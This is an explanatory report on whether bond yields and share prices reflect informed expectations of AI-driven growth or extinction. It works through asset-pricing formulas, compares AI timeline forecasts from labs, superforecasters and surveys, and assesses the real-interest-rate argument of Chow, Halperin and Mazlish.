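# Do market prices reflect informed expectations of AI-driven growth, and how can investors act on disagreement?

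## How a market price can contain a belief about AI

A bond or a share is a claim on future payments, so its price depends on what investors expect to happen before those payments arrive. Someone who thinks that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon make the economy grow several times faster has reason to save less, borrow more and hold different assets than someone who thinks AI will matter about as much as the spreadsheet did. When investors with enough money act on one of these views, prices move. Economists have long used prices to infer what investors expect, and since 2023 several papers have done this for AI.

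*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards, particularly through consumption or the risk of human extinction. Andrews and Farboodi reason that if investors take that possibility seriously, it should affect long-term asset prices in general, even those of US government bonds, which have no direct connection with AI. But inferring a probability from a price requires a theory of how expectations affect prices, and much of the dispute over market beliefs about AI is about that theory.

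### Payoffs and discount factors

The standard theory begins with one investor deciding whether to buy a little more of an asset. Cochrane, in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, sets out the choice. Buying costs the investor some consumption now, and the asset's payoff gives some back later. The investor keeps buying until the satisfaction lost today equals the satisfaction expected from the payoff, marked down for impatience. Rearranging that condition gives

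p = E(m × x)

where p is the price, x is the payoff, and E is the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. The remaining term, m, is the discount factor. For each possible future, or "state", it measures what one more unit of consumption there is worth to investors today, per unit of probability. It is high for states in which people will be poor, because an extra dollar then means a lot to them, and low for states in which they will be rich.

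The same formula splits into two parts:

p = E(x)/R + cov(m, x)

R is one plus the riskless interest rate, so the first part is the ordinary present value of the average payoff. The second part is a covariance that adjusts for when the asset pays. It is positive if the asset tends to pay more when investors are short of money, and negative if it tends to pay more when they have plenty. An asset that collapses in recessions therefore sells for less than one with the same average payoff that collapses in booms. In exchange, buyers of the recession-prone asset earn an extra average return, called the risk premium.

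### Believed and price-implied probabilities

The timing correction matters a lot for AI, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in ten years the economy will be in either an AI state, which every investor thinks has a 20% chance, or an ordinary state, which they think has an 80% chance. The discount factor in the ordinary state is 0.8. Investors can trade a riskless bond that pays $1 in ten years in either state, and an "AI claim" that pays $1 in ten years only in the AI state.

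The ordinary state contributes 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 cents, to the price of the bond. The AI state contributes 20% of its discount factor, which depends on what life in that state is like for investors. Dividing the price of the AI claim by the price of the bond gives the price-implied probability, which an outsider would infer by assuming that investors value a dollar equally in both states.

| Investors in the AI state | Discount factor there | Price of AI claim | Price of bond | Price-implied probability | Yearly yield on bond |
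|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much richer | 0.4 | 8 cents | 72 cents | 11% | 3.3% |
| Poorer | 1.6 | 32 cents | 96 cents | 33% | 0.4% |
| Extinct | 0 | 0 cents | 64 cents | 0% | 4.6% |

All three rows assume the same 20% belief. Investors who expect AI to make them rich will not pay much for a dollar that arrives when they already have plenty, so the price-implied probability is about half the believed one. Investors who expect AI to take their livelihoods will pay extra for the AI claim because it works as insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this insurance motive. In the model, AI shares pay out when the economy booms but the households holding them have to consume less, so those households bid up the price. In the last row, nobody is left to spend the dollar, so a claim on it is worthless however likely the event is. Consistent with this, Chen finds that a higher chance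 of extinction narrows the valuation gap between AI shares and others. Andrews and Farboodi point out that the discount factor could also reach zero in an economy so abundant that everyone can consume without limit.

The example also assumed that investors agree, but they do not. Campbell (2014), in *Empirical Asset Pricing*, covers the case where beliefs differ. For any investor who can trade freely, the price of a dollar in a given state equals that investor's own probability for the state multiplied by her own discount factor. Campbell calls this product a "util-prob", Paul Samuelson's term. An investor who puts the chance of the AI state at 40% finds the 8-cent claim in the first row cheap and buys it. Each purchase makes her richer in that state, so another dollar there is worth less to her and her discount factor falls. She stops buying when it reaches 0.2, because 40% × 0.2 is 8 cents.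 She and the 20% investor then accept the same price, so nobody can recover either belief from the price alone.

An investor may therefore want more AI exposure than the average person without thinking that the price is wrong. A commenter on a 2023 forum post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if money can do more good in a world where AI turns out to have enormous effects, then AI shares are cheap for charitable donors even at a price that is fair for everyone else.

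### Market efficiency, and why it is hard to test

According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect available information, so nobody can reliably profit from it. Fama (1970) gave the classic statement of this hypothesis in *Efficient Capital Markets* and sorted tests of it by the information that prices are supposed to reflect. The weak form covers only past prices, so if it holds, no trading rule based on a chipmaker's past share prices beats the market. The semi-strong form covers all public information, which for AI would include benchmark results, company accounts and published research. The strong form adds information that only some people hold, such as what a laboratory's staff know about an unreleased model.

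Fama called the full hypothesis extreme and did not expect it to be literally true. He found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and limited evidence against the strong form. In Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*, Cochrane adds that share prices usually jump when inside information comes out, so the earlier prices did not fully contain it. Some of the best-informed people on AI are insiders, so a share price could reflect every public fact without reflecting what they know.

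Market efficiency also does not require investors to foresee the future. A crash is evidence against it only if available information made the crash predictable, so the steep fall in AI shares after early October 2026 does not by itself refute it. Disagreement about AI does not refute it either. Fama argued that investors can interpret the same facts in opposite ways without the market being inefficient, unless some of them consistently make better judgments than those reflected in prices.

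Showing that a price is wrong requires a model of risk and return to estimate what the right price would have been. Every test of market efficiency therefore also tests the model, which economists call the joint-hypothesis problem. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* illustrates this with the capital asset pricing model, in which a share's expected return depends only on how strongly the share moves with the whole market. Researchers have found returns that do not fit the model, but they cannot tell from this alone whether investors make mistakes or the model leaves out a risk that investors rightly care about. Fama remarked in *Fama Interview in FAJ* (2015) that almost all pricing models, in turn, assume efficient markets.

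The AI debate has this problem. When Chow and colleagues observed in January 2023 that long-term real interest rates (interest rates after subtracting expected inflation) were low, they suggested that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. Both explanations assume that expecting such AI would raise rates. A paper by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), presents a model in which expecting it lowers them. Under that model, low rates are not evidence for either explanation. Claims that AI shares are in a bubble have the same weakness. A bubble is the part of a price that exceeds fundamental value, and *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) acknowledges that fundamental value has to come from a model of future cash flows and discount rates.

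If we assume that the market is efficient, we can also infer forecasts from prices. Campbell describes an early example from 1975, when Fama assumed that the real interest rate was constant, so any change in ordinary interest rates had to come from a change in expected inflation. This fitted US data from 1953 to 1971 well, but soon afterwards real rates began to swing widely and the method stopped working. Inferring beliefs about AI from prices can fail in the same way if an assumption that has held for decades stops being true.

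### What bonds measure and what shares measure

The number of assumptions the inference needs depends on the asset. A riskless bond pays the same amount in every state, so x equals 1 and the pricing formula reduces to p = E(m), the average discount factor. This requires no assumptions about how any company will perform, which is why Andrews and Farboodi work mainly with government bonds.

Three beliefs about the future affect real interest rates. If people expect to be richer later, they feel less need to save, and lenders can demand a higher rate. If they become less sure of their future consumption, they save more as a precaution, and the rate falls. If they doubt that they will be alive, they have less reason to save, and the rate rises. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives this last effect, along with growth, as a reason for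 AI to raise rates. In practice, the cleanest measure of real rates is the yield on TIPS, the US government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. Ordinary government bonds promise a fixed number of dollars, so their yields also contain a forecast of inflation.

The table shows that a bond's yield is an imprecise measure of beliefs about AI. With no chance of the AI state, the bond would cost 80 cents and yield 2.3% a year. A 20% chance of either riches or extinction raises the yield, so a high yield alone cannot show which one investors expect. A 20% chance of an AI state that leaves investors poorer lowers it. The discount factor in a bond price also reflects the prospects of the people who trade bonds, which may differ from those of the economy as a whole.

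Share prices depend on the same discount factor and also on the firm's expected payments to its owners. Chow and colleagues give four reasons why this makes them a poor gauge of AI expectations. First, shares would be worth nothing if AI killed everyone, so fear of that outcome offsets hope of higher profits in the price. Second, even if AI goes well, shareholders may not receive the profits. OpenAI, for example, then had a cap on its investors' returns, and a government might nationalise a firm whose technology had become that powerful. Third, the firm that succeeds may not be publicly listed. Fourth, faster growth would raise both profits and the interest rate used to discount them. In the simplest valuation formula, a share's price is yearly profit per share divided by the discount rate, so a firm that earns $5 a share is worth $100 a share at a rate of 5%. If its profit doubles but the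 rate rises to 12%, the share is worth $83. Whether faster growth raises or lowers share prices depends on how willing people are to shift consumption from one period to another, and economists disagree about how willing they are.

In the forum version of their paper, Chow and colleagues called the attempt to read AI expectations from shares futile, and a commenter there thought this went too far. The commenter argued that semiconductor firms are mostly listed, that new rivals cannot easily displace them, and that their shares could be compared with the rest of the stock market rather than judged by their absolute level. This comparison removes much of the effect of a rise in discount rates, which hits all shares to some degree. But it gives evidence only about chipmakers' profits, which could be very high in an investment boom that never changes the economy's growth rate.

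### Three separate questions

That last possibility shows how easily three different questions run together in talk about AI and markets:

- Will AI transform the economy?
- Will the listed firms profit from it?
- Does today's price already allow for those profits?

Economic growth, company profits and investor returns from AI need not move together. AI could transform the economy while competition passes nearly all the gains to customers. Listed firms could also earn a great deal from AI products that don't change national growth. Andrews and Farboodi likewise distinguish belief in AI's transformative potential from belief in profit opportunities. Even an investor who is right about both the economy and the firms will probably lose money if the share price assumes that profits will triple and they only double.

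An exchange of comments from early 2023, under the same forum post, illustrates the second and third questions. Microsoft was about to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, and one commenter had heard that the deal might bring in up to $105 billion. Microsoft was trading at about ten times its revenue, so he estimated that the deal could add $1 trillion, or about 60%, to the company's value. Another commenter pointed out that the multiple applies to annual revenue, while the $105 billion would presumably arrive over many years. When Microsoft announced the investment, its shares rose about 1%, no more than on an ordinary day. The first commenter thought that investors had probably expected the deal and that the price already included much of its value. He still didn't think the price reflected large AI profits, so he concluded that the market was wrong and bought the shares. The 1% rise is consistent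 with his reading, but it is equally consistent with investors having considered OpenAI's prospects and judged them modest.

Investors can profit only from a gap between the price and their own view, and they need to know which of the three questions they disagree with the market about. Forecasters can use prices to check predictions of when transformative AI will arrive against the judgment of people with their own money at stake. For policymakers, prices are evidence of how seriously investors take AI's effects. Prices also steer capital towards or away from building AI, so errors in them have consequences well beyond the stock market.

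## What informed people expect from AI

An investor who thinks a price is wrong needs a forecast to compare it with, but people who follow AI closely disagree widely. Some expect AI to surpass the best AI researchers in 2027, while others expect it to match strong professionals around 2050. Their growth forecasts differ even more.

### When AI will reach which milestone

The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, makes some of the earliest predictions. Its latest are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers a standing panel of scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and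 colleagues, 2026) compares the expectations of staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with those of US adults. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide) reports the view of Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind.

| Source and group | Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown |
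| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Commercial AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median year 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, median year 2047 |
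| Sacher and colleagues, Anthropic staff | August 2026 | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% expect it |
| Sacher and colleagues, US adults | August 2026 | Same | 39% expect it |
| Tom's Guide, Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 2028 or 2029 |

Some of this spread comes from differences between the questions. An AI system could replace a company's researchers without ever going on sale, and a Nobel-level discovery is a single achievement. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI concerns economic use and requires a system that is commercially available, outperforms professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks they do, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. The panellists also had to predict when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which could happen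 some time after it appears. A footnote in the same publication sets a different bar, top human performance. Someone could therefore expect automated AI research in 2027 and the panel's AGI in the late 2030s without contradiction.

Different definitions cannot explain the whole gap, though. Lifland and colleagues' second milestone requires at least as much ability as the panel's AGI, and they give it a 35–65% chance before 2028. The median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, which together imply a roughly 20% chance by 2039. Both groups could be right only if the system stayed inside a laboratory, or remained too expensive, for more than a decade.

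The panel also answered half a year earlier, before some important evidence appeared. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced their new forecast most. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But the assessment cannot explain much of the disagreement with the panel, because the AI Futures Project already had short timelines in the summer, when its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds that AI would surpass the best human researchers before 2029.

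The project's forecasts have also moved a lot within a year. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, the project's model put superintelligence at 2034 in an update from the end of December 2025. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. At the time, their models gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress in November by as much as they now infer from METR's work. We would expect such revisions from people who take new evidence seriously, but an investor who adopts the November forecast should be ready for it to change again.

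The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz is more cautious about the same evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he thinks an AI able to fully automate AI research is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027.

### How much the economy will grow

Interest rates depend on how fast people expect their consumption to grow, so a date for a technical milestone is not enough to judge them. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made one of the lowest growth estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. His method multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will profitably affect within ten years by the average cost saving on those tasks. He put the share at about 4.6% and the saving at about 14.4%, and

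0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.007

which is a gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

Even if AI affected half of all tasks and cut their cost by 40%, the formula would give a gain of only 20% over ten years, or slightly less than two percentage points a year. In forecasts of "explosive" growth, often taken to mean 30% a year or more, AI also speeds up invention, including the invention of better AI, so each gain makes the next one come sooner. These forecasts rely on this feedback, which the formula leaves out. Acemoglu and the explosive-growth forecasters therefore disagree about both how many tasks AI can do and whether the feedback will be strong enough to change the whole economy.

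Sacher and colleagues surveyed two groups and put their answers into Anthropic's economic model, according to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). For 2030, the median US adult's answers implied growth of 5.4% and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. Actual US growth in the previous year was 2.2%, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report on the survey.

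These growth rates are the model's outputs, and respondents may never have had them in mind. On average, US workers expected AI to be able to do 28% of their own work by 2030. Many people who believe that would probably be surprised to learn that they had forecast growth of more than twice the recent rate. The difference between the groups is more informative than either level, and beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to that difference. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that a task well suited to AI takes them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff.

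Staff don't expect everyone to share in this growth. IT之家 reports that most expect US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, up from 4.2% now. Such uneven growth could make some investors richer and others poorer, which would push interest rates in opposite directions.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to electricity, 24% to agriculture and 11% to the rise of humans. Together, the last two give a 35% chance of an impact on the scale of agriculture or greater, well above the roughly 20% chance implied for AGI by 2039. Some experts may think AI can transform society before it meets the institute's definition of AGI. A minority with very high expectations could also produce the difference, because the first figure is an average and the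 second comes from medians.

### Who counts as informed

Staff at AI companies have seen models that nobody outside has used. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports on a survey of 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 US adults. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each group think current systems can design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. Nine in ten staff expect AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public.

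Privileged access could explain the gap even if the groups agree about the present, though TecnoAndroid argues otherwise. Someone who has watched several unreleased models arrive in quick succession has learned mainly about the speed of progress, and that would affect their forecasts rather than their ratings of today's systems.

Still, staff differ from the public in more than their access. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and employees who own part of the company benefit if others come to share their expectations. Occupation and experience matter too. Americans in computing, engineering and science who use AI regularly expect it to be able to do 40% of their work by 2030, compared with averages of 28% for US workers and 75% for Anthropic staff. The survey does not show how much of the remaining difference comes from inside knowledge.

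Company leaders have a further reason to sound urgent. In December 2025 Hassabis thought AGI might be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he had cut this to two or three. What he saw at work may well have changed his mind, but Tom's Guide reports that he also acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously.

Forecasters usually have less at stake, and superforecasters have a record of being right, though mostly on other subjects, and they have sometimes underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. One miss proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. In spring 2026 the institute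 asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR measured a new Anthropic model at 3.1 hours, slightly below those medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

A panel's median also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. People with short timelines are a small world in which many know one another, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so ten similar forecasts from them may provide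 much less evidence than ten independent ones.

Stock analysts know little about unreleased models, but they study companies' orders, costs and competitors, so they are better placed than most AI researchers to judge whether listed firms will profit from AI. No group is the best informed on every question that matters to an investor. For example, an investor who trusts AI lab staff on the speed of research has no particular reason to trust them on chipmakers' profit margins.

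### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much relevant information can stay inside a company. Over 11 weeks from mid-August to late October 2026, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the main findings. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in research.

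The strongest public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain this. It also saw no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop further progress within a year, but it had changed its mind about this several times as it learned new details.

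Staff estimates suggest a much larger effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. If progress has only doubled, either staff overestimate how much AI helps them or research depends heavily on things other than their output, such as how long experiments take to run.

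Anthropic used its right to redact METR's report, and METR disclosed that the company had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

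In August, Anthropic had also told the public less than it knew. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in that month's public risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

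An investor relying on public documents between August and 5 November therefore had less information than Anthropic's managers. The difference between "not yet double" and "just below double" is small, and the redacted evidence probably matters more because it bears on what is driving the acceleration and whether it will continue. Prices have been able to reflect METR's conclusion since 5 November, but outside investors still cannot examine most of the evidence behind it. Some forecasters shortened their timelines sharply in response, while one sceptic quoted by Mother Jones thought the report was missing too much.

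Faster progress on well-specified tasks may also do less for the economy than benchmark scores suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI. He finds that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than influential forecasts assume, and that the gap is widening. His argument rests mainly on those two companies because Anthropic has not released usage data as detailed as OpenAI's.

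## The argument from real interest rates

If bond investors shared the most aggressive of these forecasts and expected growth to follow, long-term real interest rates would probably be much higher than they are. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a forum post in January 2023. The US 30-year real rate had ended 2022 at 1.6%, and they concluded that markets were decisively rejecting the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years.

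They have reworked the argument several times since. In the post they showed that high real rates had tended to come before fast growth, but acknowledged that this did not establish cause. In November 2023 Chow and colleagues turned the post into a draft paper, in which they checked the theory in several families of economic models, added survey data from 89 countries and claimed that higher growth expectations cause higher real rates. They repeated the causal claim in the abstract of a December 2024 draft, reproduced in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025). Andrews and Farboodi describe the evidence in the latest draft, from June 2026, more cautiously, as a positive correlation between medium-term real rates and both expected and realised growth.

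### Deriving the real rate

The price of a riskless bond equals the average discount factor, which depends partly on savers' impatience and their chance of survival. A saver deciding whether to buy a bond that pays one unit of consumption in h years values satisfaction then at only e^(−ρh) times satisfaction today, where ρ is her yearly rate of impatience. If the yearly chance of extinction is δ, her chance of being alive to spend the money is e^(−δh), and she will pay proportionally less for the bond.

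Growth matters because an extra dollar means less to a richer person. A number γ, which economists call risk aversion, sets how much less. When γ is 1 (log utility), someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much from an extra dollar. If consumption grows at a rate g, growth multiplies the value of the payoff by e^(−γgh). Putting the three factors together gives the bond's price:

P = e^(−(ρ + δ + γg)h)

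The yield is the rate r at which e^(−rh) equals that price, so

r = ρ + γg + δ

So far the saver knows exactly how fast consumption will grow. If she doesn't, she saves more as a precaution, which lowers the yield. If growth follows a bell curve around its average with yearly variance v, the full formula is

r = ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²v

Ordinary ups and downs in the economy hardly affect this last term. With log utility and a standard deviation of two percentage points in growth, it lowers the yield by only 0.02 percentage points. It becomes large when people think growth might be either 2% or 30%.

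Good AI outcomes enter the formula through g and bad ones through δ, but both raise r because they weaken the motive to save. Chow and colleagues give an example with 1% impatience and log utility. Growth of 2% then implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30%, if everyone were certain of it, would imply 31%. That last figure depends heavily on γ, which economists usually put between about 0.5 and 5. Across that range, 30% growth would imply a rate between 16% and 151%. Real rates in Chow and colleagues' historical data never exceeded 5%.

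### A ten-year example

Few investors would be certain of explosive growth, so it is more useful to model them as giving it a probability. Still assuming 1% impatience, log utility and 2% growth, and ignoring ordinary fluctuations, a ten-year bond that pays $1 at maturity costs e^(−0.3), or 74.1 cents, and yields 3%.

Now suppose investors see a 20% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year after year five. If they knew that this would happen, they would pay only e^(−1.7), or 18.3 cents, for the bond. The price is the average over the two futures:

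0.8 × 74.1 + 0.2 × 18.3 = 62.9 cents

This corresponds to a yield of about 4.6%. If there is instead a 20% chance of extinction within the ten years, the second future contributes nothing to the price. The price is then 0.8 × 74.1, or 59.3 cents, and the yield is about 5.2%. The table shows the same calculation for a 30-year bond and for other probabilities.

| What investors believe | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
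|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at 2% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% chance of 30% growth after year five | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| 20% chance of extinction within ten years, none later | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| 50% chance of 30% growth after year five | 7.7% | 5.3% |
| 30% growth after year five, for certain | 17.0% | 26.3% |

The 30-year yields in the middle rows are surprisingly low. In the second row, the model gives a yield less than half the 7.7% suggested by adding 1% for impatience to average growth of 6.7% a year over the thirty years. Investors in the explosive future are so rich that a dollar is worth almost nothing to them, so the ordinary future determines nearly all of the bond's price.

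This puts a ceiling on how far any AI scenario can raise a yield. The worst it can do is make the bond worthless in that future. If investors give the scenario a probability q, the bond keeps at least 1 − q of its ordinary price, and the h-year yield rises by at most

−ln(1 − q)/h

A scenario to which investors assign a 20% probability can raise the ten-year yield by at most 2.2 percentage points and the thirty-year yield by at most 0.74 points, however fast the economy grows. At a 50% probability, the limits are 6.9 and 2.3 points. Yields reach the extraordinary levels in the last row only when investors are nearly certain that the scenario will happen.

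### What the test can exclude

The ceiling weakens one conclusion of the original post, in which Chow and colleagues inferred from low real rates that markets saw no high probability of transformative AI for at least 30 to 50 years. The inference holds if "high" means 80% or 90%, but not if it means 20%, because the US 30-year real rate rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6% at the end of that year, a rise more than twice the most that a 20% scenario could have added.

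Ten-year yields provide a sharper test of short timelines. The AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If investors agreed, and expected such AI to bring 30% growth starting two years from now, the ten-year real yield would be about 3.75 points higher in the simple model. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), that yield was 2.91% on 2 December, so without AI it would have to be about −0.8%. It fell below −1% in early 2022, but such a low baseline is hard to believe now, when the US economy is growing quickly and the Federal Reserve is expected to raise rates this month. Bond investors as a group probably don't hold both beliefs, though they might accept the forecast about AI and doubt that growth would follow so quickly.

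The weak point in any such calculation is the baseline, the yield that would prevail if nobody expected transformative AI, because nobody can observe it. If the baseline is one percentage point lower than we think, the ceiling implies that investors' probability of transformative AI could be 10 percentage points higher than we would infer from a ten-year bond, and 26 points higher than we would infer from a thirty-year bond, even in the most extreme scenario. The difference is larger in milder scenarios.

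In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview from 31 March, Halperin now describes the test as a simple gut check that rules out the most extreme scenario over a short horizon. He thinks growth of 5% would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates. With log utility, going from 2% to 5% growth adds three points to the real rate, but Halperin estimates that long-term rates had already risen by three to four points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy.

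### Growth and real rates in the data

Under log utility, real rates should rise one for one with expected growth. Chow and colleagues test this in their November 2023 draft using professional economists' ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation. They compare the growth forecasts with ten-year real interest rates, which they measure in two ways and adjust for the risk of government default.

Chow and colleagues first measure real rates with yields on inflation-linked bonds. In about 400 observations, they find that one extra percentage point of expected GDP growth goes with a real rate 0.60 points higher. Measuring real rates as ordinary bond yields minus expected inflation lets them include many more countries, but the slope drops to 0.19. Growth expectations account for roughly a quarter of the variation in real rates in the first sample and about 1% in the second. The researchers suspect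 that inflation and default risk in emerging markets make the second measure noisy. They trust comparisons of changes over time more. The slope in those comparisons averages 0.53, but growth expectations explain at most a tenth of the variation.

These slopes are better evidence that real rates rise with expected growth than of how much they rise. A slope of 0.6 would turn a jump from 2% to 30% growth into a 17-point rise in the real rate instead of 28, and even that estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. The fitted line for inflation-linked bonds also gives a lower real rate at 2% expected growth, about −0.9% compared with 3% in the worked example. The line averages over many countries and includes the years of very low rates after 2008, so it is a poor baseline for the United States in late 2026. Still, a baseline very close to −0.9% would make today's ten-year yield consistent with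 a 35% chance of explosive growth from 2029.

Earlier researchers mostly found a modest or even negative link between growth and real rates. Andrews and Farboodi list Hansen and Seshadri (2013), Hamilton and colleagues (2016), Borio and colleagues (2017), Lunsford and West (2019) and Rogoff and colleagues (2024), and note that these studies used shorter-term rates, other measures of expected inflation, or both. Either choice could hide the relationship. When a central bank raises rates to cool the economy, growth slows for a while, so high rates can coincide with low growth over a year or two. Many studies also estimate expected inflation from past inflation. In September 2023, for example, US prices had risen 3.7% over the year, but professional forecasters expected 2.7% inflation. A researcher who used the past figure would have underestimated the real rate by one percentage point.

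These are good reasons to prefer long-term rates and actual forecasts. Even so, the larger of Chow and colleagues' own samples gives a slope of 0.19 with almost no explanatory power, a result fairly similar to the weak link in the earlier studies.

Chow and colleagues also compare real rates with later growth. In US, British, Australian and Canadian data, higher ten-year real rates came before faster growth over the next ten years, and longer horizons in the US and Britain show the same pattern. At the US ten-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022, their fitted line gives a growth forecast of 2.6% a year. But the periods overlap and the four economies tend to move together, so the charts contain far fewer independent cases than data points. In November 2023 Chow and colleagues were still working on a test that would use news about patents to separate cause from correlation.

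The evidence on extinction is more indirect. No market has priced a known change in the chance of human extinction, so Chow and colleagues look at how people behave when their own life expectancy changes. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both results suggest that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, though neither involves interest rates.

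Cold War surveys come closer to a shared risk of catastrophe, but Chow and colleagues describe them inconsistently. In the post, they report that people who feared nuclear war saved less. In the paper, they link that fear to higher saving in US surveys but lower saving across 19 countries. The surveys are therefore weak evidence for either view.

### More goods or new goods

The formula treats growth as having more of the same goods. In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, which the economist Tyler Cowen posted on his blog Marginal Revolution, Nicholas Decker objects that growth also brings better and entirely new goods. Televisions have become cheaper, so people can buy more of them, but they have also become much better. If goods improve greatly while their prices stay the same, a dollar will buy more satisfaction in the future than it does today. People would then want to save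 more, so expecting AGI could lower interest rates.

Suppose a household expects a treatment that slows ageing to go on sale in 2036. The household may well be richer by then, but it still has a very good reason to save for the treatment.

Chow and colleagues accept the logic. They cite the economist Philip Trammell, who showed that new goods can keep an extra dollar valuable however much people consume. In that case, beneficial AI would leave real rates unchanged, although the risk of extinction would still raise them. The same would be true if people cared only about how much they consume relative to others, because growth that raised everyone's consumption equally would not make anyone feel richer.

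Real rates have tended to be higher when economists expected more growth, even though past growth also brought new goods. So new goods have probably not cancelled the effect of growth on rates in the past. AI could change this, however. Halperin himself hopes that it will bring biomedical progress and many kinds of new consumer goods. If it also lengthens lives, the Malawi evidence suggests that people would save more, which would lower rates. The objection therefore weakens the inference from low rates to low growth expectations, but has little effect on the inference about extinction.

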